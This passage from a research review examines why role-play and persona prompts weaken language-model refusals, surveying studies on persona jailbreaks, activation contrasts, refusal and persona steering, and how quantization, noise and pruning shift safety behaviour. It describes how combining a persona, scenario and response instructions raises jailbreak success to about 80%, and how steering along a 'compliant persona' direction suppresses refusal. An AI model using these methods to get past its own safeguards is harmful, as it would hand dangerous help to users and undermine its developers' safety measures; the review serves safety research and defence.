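The four moral levels come from *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well models can act. Leading models played 800 characters from fiction, 200 at each level, and a judge model deducted points for anything out of character. The average score fell from 3.21 for paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Letting the models reason first did not help. Claude Opus 4.1 ranked 16th of 18 at playing villains, although it was near the top of a general chat leaderboard. With reasoning switched on, it wrote a contest between two scheming manipulators as a shouting match.

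If a role replaced the assistant's values with the character's, models should play villains about as well as heroes. They play villains less well, which suggests that safety training still influences them inside the role, as the script account assumes. But some of the difficulty may have other causes. Manipulation is harder to write than kindness, and villains made up only 2.6% of the characters in the full dataset, so models may have had fewer examples to learn from.

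Acting quality falls most between flawed but good characters and egoists, which is also where Qin and colleagues found the jump in attack success. A model may pick up the crude idea that bad people do bad things, which is all a jailbreak requires, without being able to portray a bad person well.

### How to detect a learned script

Psychology experiments offer a cleaner way to test whether a model is acting out something it has read, because its training data probably describe both the experiment and the expected result. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, based such a test on Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people compare the lengths of lines after several actors have all given the same wrong answer. People go along with the wrong answer about a third of the time. Bose gave models the same task, with a script supplying the actors' answers.

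The test independently varied the framing and the content. The prompt either told the model that it was taking part in a replication of Asch's experiment or described the task as ordinary group work. The content was either the familiar lines or an invented equivalent, matching strings of made-up symbols. If an effect appears only when the prompt names the experiment, the model is probably responding to what it knows or infers about the experiment. If the effect appears only with the familiar content, the model may be repeating a remembered result.

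Without a persona, two Llama models almost never conformed in any version, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B never conformed when the experiment was disguised. When the prompt named the experiment, gpt-oss-120B conformed 83.3% of the time with lines and 39.2% with symbols. When it conformed, it stated the correct answer and then overrode it. This is a clear case of misbehaviour by script, because the model could still answer correctly. When the prompt named the experiment and also gave the model an agreeable persona, Llama 3.3 70B conformed 46.2% of the time with lines but only 3.8% with symbols, as a model repeating a remembered result would.

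Bose ran other classic experiments only on gpt-oss-120B. Anchoring is the pull of an arbitrary number on an estimate. Framing is the tendency to prefer a sure option when a choice is described in terms of gains, and a gamble when described in terms of losses. The sunk cost effect is the tendency to continue a bad project because of what one has already spent. The table gives results with no persona. For anchoring, 0 means the number had no effect and 1 means the model's estimate moved all the way to it. The other rows give rates or differences between rates.

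| Effect | Disguised, familiar | Disguised, invented | Named, familiar | Named, invented | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Anchoring | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| Framing | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Sunk cost | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

The framing effect also appeared only when it was named, but it was stronger with invented content, so the model wasn't just repeating textbook numbers. It may have learned the general idea that people in framing experiments are inconsistent. Anchoring depended on whether the model already knew the answer, and when a quantity is invented, it is arguably sensible to base an estimate on the only number available. Naming the sunk cost effect made no difference, although it is as famous as the others, so a model can know about an effect without reproducing it.

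Naming an experiment can also work as an instruction, since the word "conformity" hints at what to do. Bose suggests giving the wrong name, such as calling a conformity task an anchoring study, but has not yet tried it. The tests also used only one familiar and one invented scenario for each effect, and the training data may have included something like the invented material. A zero in the disguised version also doesn't show that a model resists pressure in general. With no persona, Llama 3.1 8B never conformed when judging lines, but Hu and Qu swayed it and five other models on harder questions by repeating a wrong answer.

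Another experiment produced a result that the script account doesn't predict. Bose asked gpt-oss-120B to divide points between members of two arbitrary groups, and it sometimes refused. In the named version with familiar groups, it refused 23.8% of the time with no persona, 2.5% as an agreeable person and 1.9% as a disagreeable one. Opposite personas both reduced refusal, whereas Qin and colleagues found that good and bad characters had opposite effects on several models. Dividing points is harmless, so the personas may only have removed excessive caution. The result still suggests that having a persona can affect refusal, whatever the persona is like.

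The same design could test a drunk persona. An experimenter would compare a persona drunk on alcohol with one who had taken an invented drug, and describe the same effects on behaviour for both. If alcohol raised attack success much more, the model would probably be drawing on what people have written about drink. If both raised it equally, the description would be enough and that writing would add little. A third version could call the invented drug an intoxicant without describing its effects, to test whether the model associates intoxication in general with misbehaviour.

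## What does a role-play prompt change inside the model?

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognise the harm and then start a reply that declines. Researchers can measure these steps separately because they show up at different points in the text. The model's activations on the words of the request indicate how differently it represents harmful and harmless requests. After the request, a chat model reads a few fixed tokens that mark the start of its answer. Its activations on these tokens strongly influence how the reply begins, so they indicate whether a refusal is coming.

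### How much of the harm signal survives

Chowdhury and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. They then took the difference between the two groups' average activations, as Arditi and colleagues did to find the refusal direction. They did this at the request and at the start of the answer, with and without a role-play prompt. If r is the difference for plain requests and δ is the difference under role-play, the share of the original contrast that survives is:

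ρ = (δ · r) / (r · r)

The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding the results. A score of 1 means role-play left the contrast at full strength, and 0 means none of it remains in its original direction. If r were (4, 0) and δ were (3, 2), the score would be 12/16, or 0.75. The 2 doesn't affect the score because plain harmful and harmless requests did not differ in that direction.

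The experiment's four role-play prompts cast the model as a threat analyst, a military intelligence officer, a historian of security breaches, or an attacker in a security exercise. Four open models with 7 to 14 billion weights refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the plain requests, depending on the model and the test set. They refused between 0% and 10.4% under role-play. The table gives the surviving share of the contrast in the models' later layers on one test set, AdvBench, separating requests where role-play overturned a refusal from those where the refusal held.

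| Model | Request, refusal lost | Request, refusal held | Start of answer, refusal lost | Start of answer, refusal held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.76 | – | 0.07 | – |

Qwen3 has no figures for held refusals because it never refused under role-play. When the other three models lost the refusal, the contrast kept 0.75 to 0.80 of its normal strength at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the start of the answer. The contrast at the request was about as strong when the refusal held, so it doesn't explain which requests the models answered.

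The contrast at the start of the answer was stronger where the refusal held, at 0.26 to 0.30, but still less than a third of normal. Role-play therefore greatly weakened this signal even when the model refused, and a fairly small further drop separated refusals from answers.

Some of the held groups were tiny, because under two of the four prompts Llama still refused only four or five AdvBench requests. Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the comparison using only prompts with at least 20 held refusals, and the gap remained. They also found the same pattern in a 70-billion-parameter Llama, with role-play prompts generated by other models, and in Qwen3 with its written reasoning turned on.

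### Why the weak signal is hard to interpret

A language model processes text from left to right, so text that comes after a request can't change the activations on the request itself. The response instructions came after the request, so they couldn't have weakened the contrast measured there. The unchanged contrast therefore isn't evidence of whether the model still represented the request as harmful while following those instructions. Only the persona and the scenario, which came before the request, could have affected the measurement.

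The prompts also differed in whether they included a system message, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation. In most models, the plain requests had one and the role-play prompts did not. Gemma's format doesn't allow system messages, so neither of its conditions had one, and it showed the same pattern as the others. The system message therefore probably doesn't explain the whole effect, although it could have changed the size of the effect in the other models.

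More fundamentally, the contrast at the start of the answer partly measures the outcome it is supposed to explain. With plain prompts, the model is usually about to refuse the harmful requests and answer the harmless ones. If role-play gets it to answer both, its activations for the two kinds of request should become more alike at that point, whatever the reason. A score of 0.14 therefore confirms that the model is not about to refuse, but doesn't identify the cause.

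Chowdhury and colleagues tested whether these activations affect refusal by editing them while leaving the prompt unchanged. Adding the missing contrast back raised the refusal rate to 100% in the best cases, and removing it from plain prompts eliminated most refusals. They chose the best cases using the same requests that had supplied the contrast, so the top figures are probably too high, but the activations clearly affect refusal.

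A further test, on requests not used to build the edits, shifted the activations towards their average value without the scenario. This reduced harmful answers by 13 to 72 points, depending on the model, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. Where the edit made a model refuse almost everything, it did not repair the link between harm and refusal.

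A narrower edit was much more selective. In Llama, copying the outputs of three attention heads from a run without the scenario into a run with it reduced harmful answers by 56 points, while refusals of harmless requests rose by only 0.4 points. Random groups of heads had no comparable effect. The rest of the model could evidently still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and refuse only the harmful ones, once it no longer received the information those heads had taken from the scenario.

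In the security exercise with no persona, Llama gave a useful, safe answer to only 14% of the harmless requests and gave harmful content in reply to 31%. A weakened link between harm and refusal would not by itself make a model add harm to a harmless request, but a model writing the kind of attack report that the scene calls for might well do so. However, a judge model assigned the labels, and nobody outside the team had checked that the harmless requests were harmless.

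### The parts of a role-play prompt work together

Chowdhury and colleagues also tested every combination of the persona, the scenario and the response instructions, this time with the same system message throughout. The table shows averages across Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5. Some replies were neither refusals nor harmful answers, so the rows don't add up to 100%.

| Parts present | Attack success rate | Refusals |
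|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

With no persona, the scenario added 5.4 points on its own and 39.4 points when the instructions were present. The interaction is therefore:

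(65.8 − 26.4) − (19.3 − 13.9) = 34.0 points

With Qwen3 included, the interaction was 35.0 points.

The persona's effect depended heavily on the rest of the prompt. In the three models, it added about 4 points to a plain request, 31 to a scenario and 25 to a set of instructions. This makes sense if the model is following a script, since a colonel with no briefing to write has no particular reason to answer a harmful request.

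The interaction does not prove that there is a script. If a model refuses up to some threshold, two disturbances that are each too weak to cross it could cross it together, regardless of their meaning. Bigelow and colleagues' proposed belief formula has a similar property because it adds evidence on a log-odds scale, where equal steps produce larger percentage-point changes near 50% than near 0%. On that scale, the scenario adds about 0.4 alone and 1.7 with the instructions, so some interaction remains. This calculation is rough because the rates are averages over different models and prompts.

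The judge's labels add more uncertainty than the sample size does. The judge marked about 16% of replies as uncertain. Adding a persona to the other two parts added an average of 12.4 points across all four models, but this could become a reduction of 26.5 points if every uncertain or ambiguous label were wrong in the least favourable direction. Under the same assumption, the large effects of combining the scenario and the instructions would shrink but stay positive. Errors that lopsided are unlikely, but the persona's average effect is clearly less certain than the effects of that combination.

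### Not every jailbreak leaves recognition intact

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used separate harmfulness and refusal directions to compare three kinds of attack on Llama-3.1-8B. A persona attack left the harmfulness signal strong and suppressed the refusal signal, much as in the role-play experiments. An attack that reworded the request did the opposite, and one that disguised the request as computer code suppressed both signals.

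The rewording attack succeeded even though the refusal signal was active, so activity along the refusal direction does not guarantee a refusal. A model may need both signals to refuse, or the direction may measure something broader than a plan to refuse. In either case, measuring activity along one direction is a poor substitute for reading the reply.

Chua and colleagues also measured the signals while the model was writing its answer. Under the persona and rewording attacks, the harmfulness and refusal signals both became strong again. They concluded that the model recognises what it is writing, but too late to change its answer. If so, the persona had not disabled the process that produces the refusal signal. But they took each reading at the token where the signal peaked, which makes a strong signal easier to find.

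They then trained models to activate both directions together on harmful requests. This cut the average attack success rate by a factor of four to five on two models. But the training also rewarded explicit refusals, so, like Qin and colleagues' defence, it could have worked without correcting the original cause.

Earlier work found more loss of recognition. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), successful jailbreaks weakened the harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction in most of the models tested, by a large amount in Vicuna 13B and much less in MPT 7B. The attacks that weakened recognition most, such as poems, were not the ones that succeeded most often, so hiding the harm can't be the only way a jailbreak works. Together, the studies suggest that persona attacks mostly leave recognition in place, but they don't support the same conclusion about jailbreaks in general.

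### Steering towards a compliant persona

Zhong and Li tested the effect of a persona without a role-play prompt in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*. They computed a "compliant persona" direction in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, then added it to the activations while the models processed 313 harmful requests. Llama's refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6%.

Most of the lost refusals became degenerate replies rather than harmful answers. Of Llama's replies, 56.2% counted as degenerate and 42.2% as harmful. Counting every reply without a refusal as a success would have given an attack success rate of 98.4%.

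The degenerate label covered any reply that contained no standard refusal phrase and that neither of two classifiers flagged as harmful. It probably includes some coherent replies, such as refusals in unusual words, because 25.9% of Qwen's replies received it even without steering. Both models also stayed coherent on 50 easy, harmless questions while being steered, so steering did not make them incoherent in general, though it may have done so on difficult requests.

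Zhong and Li next tried to reverse the effect by removing the part of the activations that lay along the persona direction. Each layer of a model adds its output to a running total, so a vector added at one layer remains at later layers unless something cancels it. The table gives the refusal rates.

| Condition | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Steering only | 1.6% | 31.9% |
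| Persona direction removed at the same layer | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Persona direction removed two layers later | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Persona direction removed four layers later | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Random direction removed two layers later | 1.6% | 32.3% |

The headline result is the 96.8%, which looks like an almost complete recovery. But the experimenters removed the direction at the same layer where they had added it, immediately after adding it. Let h be the original activations, v the persona direction with a length of 1, and a the amount of steering. The two steps give:

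(h + av) − [(h + av) · v]v = h − (h · v)v

The result does not depend on the amount of steering, a, so Llama would have refused 96.8% of the requests at any steering strength, including zero. This shows that Llama can refuse normally without its usual component along this direction. It is little evidence of how the steering suppressed refusal, because the procedure cancelled the steering before it could affect any later layer.

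Removing the persona direction two layers later is a better test, because other layers had already processed the altered activations and could have passed the effect on in a different form. Removal still restored refusals to 85.9%, while removing a random direction at the same point left them at 1.6%. After four layers, removal restored only about half. The steering therefore seems to affect refusal gradually over a stretch of late layers, and the effect still depends on the added direction for a short while.

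Adding the refusal direction gave similar results. Adding it early, before the persona steering, left Llama refusing only 2.6% of requests, while adding it at two late layers brought refusals back to 65.5%. Zhong and Li concluded that the persona stopped the model from expressing a refusal it had computed. The early result is hard to rely on because one classifier flagged 98.1% of those replies as unsafe, while another judge found almost no harmful information in them, so it is unclear what the model was writing.

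It is also unclear what the direction represents. Zhong and Li found it by contrasting instructions to give full answers with instructions to refuse, deflect or withhold information, so the difference between those conditions must include some of the difference between answering and refusing. That makes it less surprising that the direction suppresses refusal than it would be if the direction came from a drunk or pirate persona.

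### Persona directions and refusal directions

Zhong and Li argue that the persona direction doesn't simply cancel the refusal direction. If it did, the two would point in opposite directions, with a cosine similarity close to −1. The measured similarity was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen.

These values are small but not negligible. Llama's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. At a similarity of −0.18, steering by 10 units along the persona direction moves the activations 1.8 units against refusal, so strong steering could shift them enough to reduce refusals. One could test this by removing the refusal component from the persona direction and steering with the rest.

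Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, found that a trait's relationship to refusal can contradict the trait's ordinary meaning. They gave models personas either by describing a personality in the prompt or by steering along directions for its traits. In Llama-3.1-8B, the direction for conscientiousness pointed away from refusal more than any other trait's did, and only the direction for neuroticism, among the traits they tested, pointed towards it.

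The behaviour partly matched this geometry. When the prompt described a highly conscientious and agreeable person, Llama gave unsafe answers 3.8% of the time. When the model was steered towards the same traits, the rate was 81.8%, the highest of any persona, even after the two methods were matched for how strongly the model expressed the personality. The unsafe answers that were inspected were coherent, so the rise wasn't caused by a classifier mistaking nonsense for harm.

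The prompt result is what you would expect if the model were following a script, because conscientious people don't usually help with crimes. The steering result looks more like an accidental side effect, where pushing the model towards an admirable trait happens to disrupt refusal. However, steering had very little effect on some models. It produced unsafe answers 61.8% of the time on average in Llama, but only 10.8% in Gemma-3-27B and 3.5% in Qwen3.5-27B, both of which were more vulnerable to personas in the prompt.

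Li and colleagues also compared the activations that the methods produced in Llama. A personality description alone and a description with example conversations gave similar activations, with cosines of 0.83 to 0.92. Activations from steering were much less similar to those from prompts, with cosines of 0.11 to 0.20. This is a serious problem for using steering to explain role-play prompts, because even if a persona direction can suppress refusal, a prompt that describes the same persona may suppress it differently or not at all.

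Overlap between traits and refusal can also make a model safer. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) examined steering during fine-tuning, which developers use to stop a model from picking up an unwanted trait. The side effects on safety were mostly good, except for sycophancy in Llama, but each result came from a single run.

The geometry also depends on where researchers measure it. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) showed that a rotation can carry the refusal direction into a model with a different architecture, where it still influences refusal, which suggests that the direction captures something general. But in their tests, a direction taken from a layer's fresh output controlled refusal, while one taken from the running total tended to produce incoherent text. The cosine between a "persona" direction and a "refusal"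 direction could therefore change depending on how each is measured.

### The assistant axis

If playing a role moves a model away from its default assistant persona, researchers might be able to measure how far it has moved. To do this, Lu and colleagues averaged a model's activations while it answered questions as itself and, separately, while it answered as each of a large set of characters. They subtracted the average over the characters from the average for the assistant, and called the resulting direction the assistant axis. Reviewers and consultants lie near the assistant's end in all three models they studied, while ghosts, bards and other theatrical characters lie towards the opposite end.

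Steering towards the assistant made persona jailbreaks much less successful, but it only slightly increased refusals, and only in some models. The models usually still answered, but with harmless advice. For example, when given a persona that favoured violence against businesses, Llama 3.3 70B recommended boycotts and complaints to regulators instead of sabotage. This fits better with the assistant axis changing what sort of person the model is writing, and therefore the advice that person gives, than with roles simply switching refusal off and the axis switching it back on.

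Zhong and Li found that the refusal direction was nearly at right angles to the assistant axis, with cosines of −0.12 in Llama and −0.06 in Qwen. This also suggests that these models represent being the assistant separately from being about to refuse, even though the assistant is the character that developers train to refuse.

Part of the axis also predates safety training. Lu and colleagues added it to two models that had only been pre-trained and asked them to complete sentences about themselves. The models increasingly described supportive jobs, such as therapist or consultant. They had learned this contrast from human writing before any assistant training, which fits the script account.

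Lu and colleagues used the axis as a defence by setting a minimum for the model's activations along it. They raised the activations to that minimum only when the model moved too far from the assistant. This removed nearly 60% of harmful responses to persona jailbreaks without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional understanding. The harmful responses that remained suggest that distance from the assistant is not the whole cause, though a stricter minimum might have removed more.

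Distance along this axis is also not a fully universal measure, because the axis varies by language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed a separate axis for 31 languages in one model, Qwen3-32B. The cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, while two separate measurements in English had a similarity of 0.969. Steering still changed how the model responded to a persona jailbreak. Across nine languages, clear help with harmful requests fell from 51.1% to 22.9% when Yoo and colleagues steered towards the assistant, and rose to 57.7% when they steered away.

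They also measured where the model's default state lay on the English axis. In languages with less text online, it lay further from the assistant's end, even though nobody had asked the model to play a role. This distance can therefore mean either that the model is playing a character or that it is writing in a language it knows less well. If the distance correlates with harmful answers, the cause could be a character's script or a loss of competence.

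### Does weakened refusal mean that something is damaged?

In experiments with persona and role-play prompts, the models usually continued to represent the harm in a request, and the risk also appeared in some models' written reasoning. This is evidence against the simple explanation that a role works by making a harmful request look harmless.

Strong recognition with weak refusal is compatible with both the script and the degradation account. Restoring refusal by editing the activations doesn't distinguish between them, because putting the missing signal back should work whether the role damaged the process or only changed the character. Zhong and Li say that a persona "gates" refusal, which could mean either that the character withholds refusal or that the role has damaged the process that produces it.

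The best evidence for a script comes from a small test that Chowdhury and colleagues ran on Llama. They changed only whether the role-play scenario presented the activity as something to carry out or something to analyse. Llama refused every request in the carry-out version and gave harmful answers to between 53% and 81% of requests in the analysis version, depending on the wording. If the role-play prompt had disabled refusal in general, Llama should not have refused every request after such a small change in meaning.

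That test used only 32 requests, and asking for instructions to carry something out also makes the harm more obvious. An impaired process might still respond to a strong enough signal, just as drunk men in the shock experiments obeyed a clear norm. The researchers also copied the outputs of the relevant attention heads between different wordings of the "analyse" version, and harmful answers fell by 12.5 points in one case and rose by 25 in another. The heads were therefore responding to more than the difference between doing and analysing.

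The strongest hint of degradation in these results comes from the cases where the model still refused under role-play. Even in those cases, role-play had removed about 70% or more of the usual contrast at the start of the answer. This may make it easier for some further change, unrelated to the role, to make the model comply. Nobody has tested this directly, and a weaker contrast might be normal for a refusal written in character.

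An experimenter could divide the weakening between the two explanations by replacing a permissive character with a principled one while keeping the scenario, instructions and prompt length fixed. If some of the contrast returned at the start of the answer, that part of the weakening would be due to the character's meaning. Any that remained would be due to role-play itself or to a long and unusual prompt, and a control with an equally long prompt and no role could separate those. A drunk character would be a natural choice for the permissive role, since none of the experiments on internal signals has used one.

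## What does real damage to safety behaviour look like?

A role-play prompt always carries a meaning, so it can't show what damage alone would do to a model. Researchers can cause damage without changing the prompt by adding random numbers to the model's activations or weights, rounding the weights, or deleting parts of the network. If a drunk persona impairs a model's ability to refuse, its effects should resemble those of at least some of these interventions.

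### Noise in the activations

*Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* (Shahani, Miandoab and Scheutz, 2025) found that adding random noise to models' activations raised harmful outputs by up to 27%. The models' step-by-step reasoning stayed largely intact, so refusal can be more fragile than reasoning.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, added activation noise to Llama-3-8B at four strengths. The table shows the model's general abilities and its safety. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and accuracy is an average over 11 standard tasks. The last three columns show attack success rates on the same set of harmful requests, scored in three ways. The HarmBench classifier checks whether a reply does what the request asks, Llama Guard checks whether the text is unsafe, and a keyword check counts every reply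 without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack.

| Activation noise | Perplexity | Accuracy | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 67.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| Weakest | 9.6 | 65.0% | 14.2% | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| Second | 12.3 | 60.6% | 20.3% | 19.3% | 23.7% |
| Third | 15.9 | 56.9% | 25.7% | 37.3% | 31.5% |
| Strongest | 22.3 | 51.8% | 23.3% | 62.7% | 56.0% |

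At the two weaker levels, the three scores roughly agree. At the strongest, 56.0% of replies contained no refusal phrase, but the HarmBench classifier found harmful help in only 23.3%. At least 32.7% of replies neither refused in the usual words nor did what the request asked. Many were probably incoherent, since the model's perplexity had nearly tripled. Llama Guard flagged more replies than the number that lacked a refusal phrase, so some of those it flagged must have contained one. The amount of usable harmful help had stopped rising, although the last two columns alone would suggest that safety kept collapsing.

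Accuracy also fell by 16 points, so the damage to this model was not limited to refusals. The noise may have been stronger in one study than in the other, and accuracy on standard tasks is not the same as step-by-step reasoning.

### Two compressed models that moved in opposite directions

Compression damages models by accident. To fit a chat model on a phone or laptop, developers often quantize it, which means rounding each weight to save memory. At 4 bits, a weight can take one of sixteen values. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) tested whether 4-bit copies of three small chat models refuse the same requests as the originals. Kaya wrote down the main tests before collecting their data, which makes it harder to pick out a lucky result afterwards.

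In one test, Kaya supplied the opening of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests and let the model continue. The original Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content 18.0% of the time and its 4-bit copy 24.2%, a rise of 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 9.8). In another test, the models received 400 jailbreak prompts and wrote their replies from the start. The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% and its 4-bit copy with 34.8%, a drop of 10.3 points (6.2 to 14.0). Each of these two models shifted in only one test, and the third model, Qwen3-4B, did not shift significantly in either.

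The compressed Llama had not become better at spotting harm. It also refused 15.2% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, up from 9.5%. Damage can evidently make a model more cautious rather than more compliant.

The size of Qwen's shift is uncertain. When Kaya labelled a sample of the replies by hand, the estimated rise was 19.4 points, with an interval from 6.0 to 33.4. The judge model tended to miss replies that began to help but were cut off by the length limit. Both methods show a rise.

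### Why individual replies flip while the rate stays put

Before testing the 4-bit copies, Kaya measured how much the results vary without any important change to the model, using 8-bit copies that predict text almost exactly as well as the originals. Running the originals twice gave identical replies every time. But the 8-bit copies reproduced only 7% to 35% of the original replies word for word, and the judge's label changed on 3.0% to 10.1% of prompts, depending on the model. The overall rate of harmful replies changed by at most about one percentage point, which is within the margin of error.

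Labels flip because a model builds its reply one token at a time. If two tokens near the start are almost equally likely, a tiny change in the weights can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply follows from that choice. When a model is close to the boundary between complying and refusing, this can turn a refusal into compliance or the reverse. Over many prompts, these flips tend to cancel out.

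Let b be the number of prompts on which only the altered model gave a harmful reply, c the number on which only the original did, and n the total. Then:

change in the rate = (b − c) / n

share of labels that flipped = (b + c) / n

When the start of the reply was supplied, compressing Qwen2.5-3B to 4 bits flipped 101 of its 562 labels, 68 towards harm and 33 away from it. Compressing Llama-3.2-3B flipped 104, with 52 in each direction. The two models were about equally unstable, but only Qwen's overall rate of harmful labels changed. If a model refuses a request but answers it after being told that it is drunk, that could be a flip of this kind. Showing that the persona had an effect requires comparing the net change over many requests with the change from an alteration that should not matter.

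### Matched perturbations

Kaya then asked whether the 4-bit shifts came from the particular rounding errors or from any disturbance of that size. If W is the original weights and E is the rounding error, the compressed model is W + E. Kaya built several models with errors of the same size but a different pattern. One subtracted the rounding error instead of adding it (W − E). Three shuffled the errors among small groups of neighbouring weights, and three replaced them with Gaussian noise (random numbers drawn from a bell curve). The table gives the percentage-point change in harmful or compliant replies.

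| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, start supplied | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit error | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirror image | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled error | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian noise | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Average of the six random versions | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

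The random versions averaged close to zero, so a disturbance of that size doesn't by itself push either model in a consistent direction. The real error does push them in a consistent direction, and reversing it appears to reverse the effect, although neither of the reversed results is significant on its own.

The mirror image also separates two kinds of effect. If a disturbance did harm simply by being a disturbance, its sign would not matter, and the real error and its mirror would change behaviour in the same way. Averaging the two results estimates this general effect, while half the difference between them estimates the part that depends on the sign. For Llama, the calculation is:

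general effect = (−10.3 + 3.7) / 2 = −3.3

sign-dependent effect = (−10.3 − 3.7) / 2 = −7.0

For Qwen, the same sums give +1.6 and +4.6. In both models, most of the shift depends on which way the error points.

The last rows of the table show a dose test, in which Kaya scaled the real error up and down and the effect grew almost in proportion to it. Half the real error raised Llama's perplexity on its own harmless replies by only about 0.5%, but it already lowered the model's rate of complying with jailbreaks by 5.8 points. A routine check of the model's general quality would probably have missed the change.

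Kaya concludes that the shifts are specific to the rounding error. Another error of the same size would indeed have a different effect, but rounding may not be special. Llama's six random versions ranged from −7.3 to +6.5, with a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the real error's −10.3 is less than two standard deviations from their average. Kaya's confidence intervals account for the choice of prompts but not the choice of random versions, and six versions are too few to show how unusual the real one is. Nearly every disturbance of this size may have its own effect on refusal, in an unpredictable direction. A study that used only one random control could easily have drawn the +6.5 and reached the wrong conclusion.

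Other compressed copies support the view that the pattern of the compression error matters more than its size. One format raised Qwen's perplexity about twice as much as the default 4-bit copy did, but Qwen's behaviour did not change in the test with a supplied start. In Llama-3-8B, Liu and colleagues found that rounding the weights to 4 bits raised perplexity from 8.3 to 9.0 and the HarmBench score from 10.7% to 21.0%, while random weight noise raised perplexity to 20.8 but the score only to 16.7%. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) uses Gaussian, reversed and shuffled errors in the same way to study a preference for pandas that models had learned in training, so the method can be applied to behaviours other than refusal.

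### Why the studies of noise disagree

Shahani and colleagues found that random noise makes models more harmful, while Kaya found that it has almost no effect on average. The amount of noise may explain much of the disagreement. The weakest activation noise that Liu and colleagues used raised perplexity by 16%, and perplexity was 15% to 20% higher in Kaya's random versions of Qwen. At that level, the HarmBench score rose by only 3.5 points, which is not far outside the range of Kaya's random results. The large increases in harmfulness came with noise that raised perplexity by 50% or more. The perplexities were measured on different texts, so the comparison is approximate. Kaya also cites Peng and colleagues, who found that random changes to the weights leave a model's average safety intact up to a certain distance.

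The change in harmful replies also depends on the model's starting rate. Suppose a disturbance flips 10% of labels regardless of what they were. A model that answers 10 of 100 harmful requests would gain 9 harmful replies and lose 1, for a rise of 8 points. A model that answers 50 of 100 would gain 5 and lose 5, for no net change. Llama-3-8B started near 10% in the noise experiment, and Kaya's Llama started at 45%. Mild disturbances don't follow this pattern because they flip only replies that were already close to the boundary. Kaya's 8-bit flips were balanced even in a model that started at 18%. Stronger noise could flip replies farther from the boundary.

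The noise also entered at different places. Altered weights distort every reply in the same way, so each altered model has its own fixed bias, and averaging over several models cancels biases in opposite directions. Experimenters usually draw new activation noise as the model runs, so a fixed bias is less likely and the results may show the general effect of disturbance more directly. Nobody has yet tested both kinds of noise on the same models and prompts at matched strengths, which is the obvious way to settle the question.

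### Pruned models

Pruning compresses a model by deleting weights. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) removed half the weights of two Llama models by several methods and looked for the refusal direction in the pruned models. Every pruned model still had a single direction that controlled refusal, but it had moved. In Llama-2-7B, the cosine similarity between the old and new directions was 0.34 to 0.54 after pruning, compared with 0.99 or higher in quantized copies.

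The pruned models were also generally easier to attack. The crudest method, which deletes the smallest weights, raised the success rate of plain harmful requests on Llama-2-7B from 16% to 60%. Chhabra and Khalili counted every reply without a refusal phrase as a success, so part of that rise may come from incoherent replies.

They attribute the loss of safety to the moved direction, but their figures fit this poorly. A gentler pruning method chooses which weights to delete by running the model on sample text. Llama-2's refusal direction moved further when the samples were refusals of harmful requests (a similarity of 0.35) than when they were ordinary instructions (0.54). Yet an attack that adds adversarial text to the request succeeded 13% of the time in the model pruned on refusals and 24% in the other. Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern. Quantization results also fit the explanation poorly,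 since Kaya found changes in refusal in quantized models, where the direction normally doesn't move. Kaya also measured how far each altered model's activations moved along the refusal direction. In several models they moved about as far as in the 4-bit copies, but those models' behaviour didn't change.

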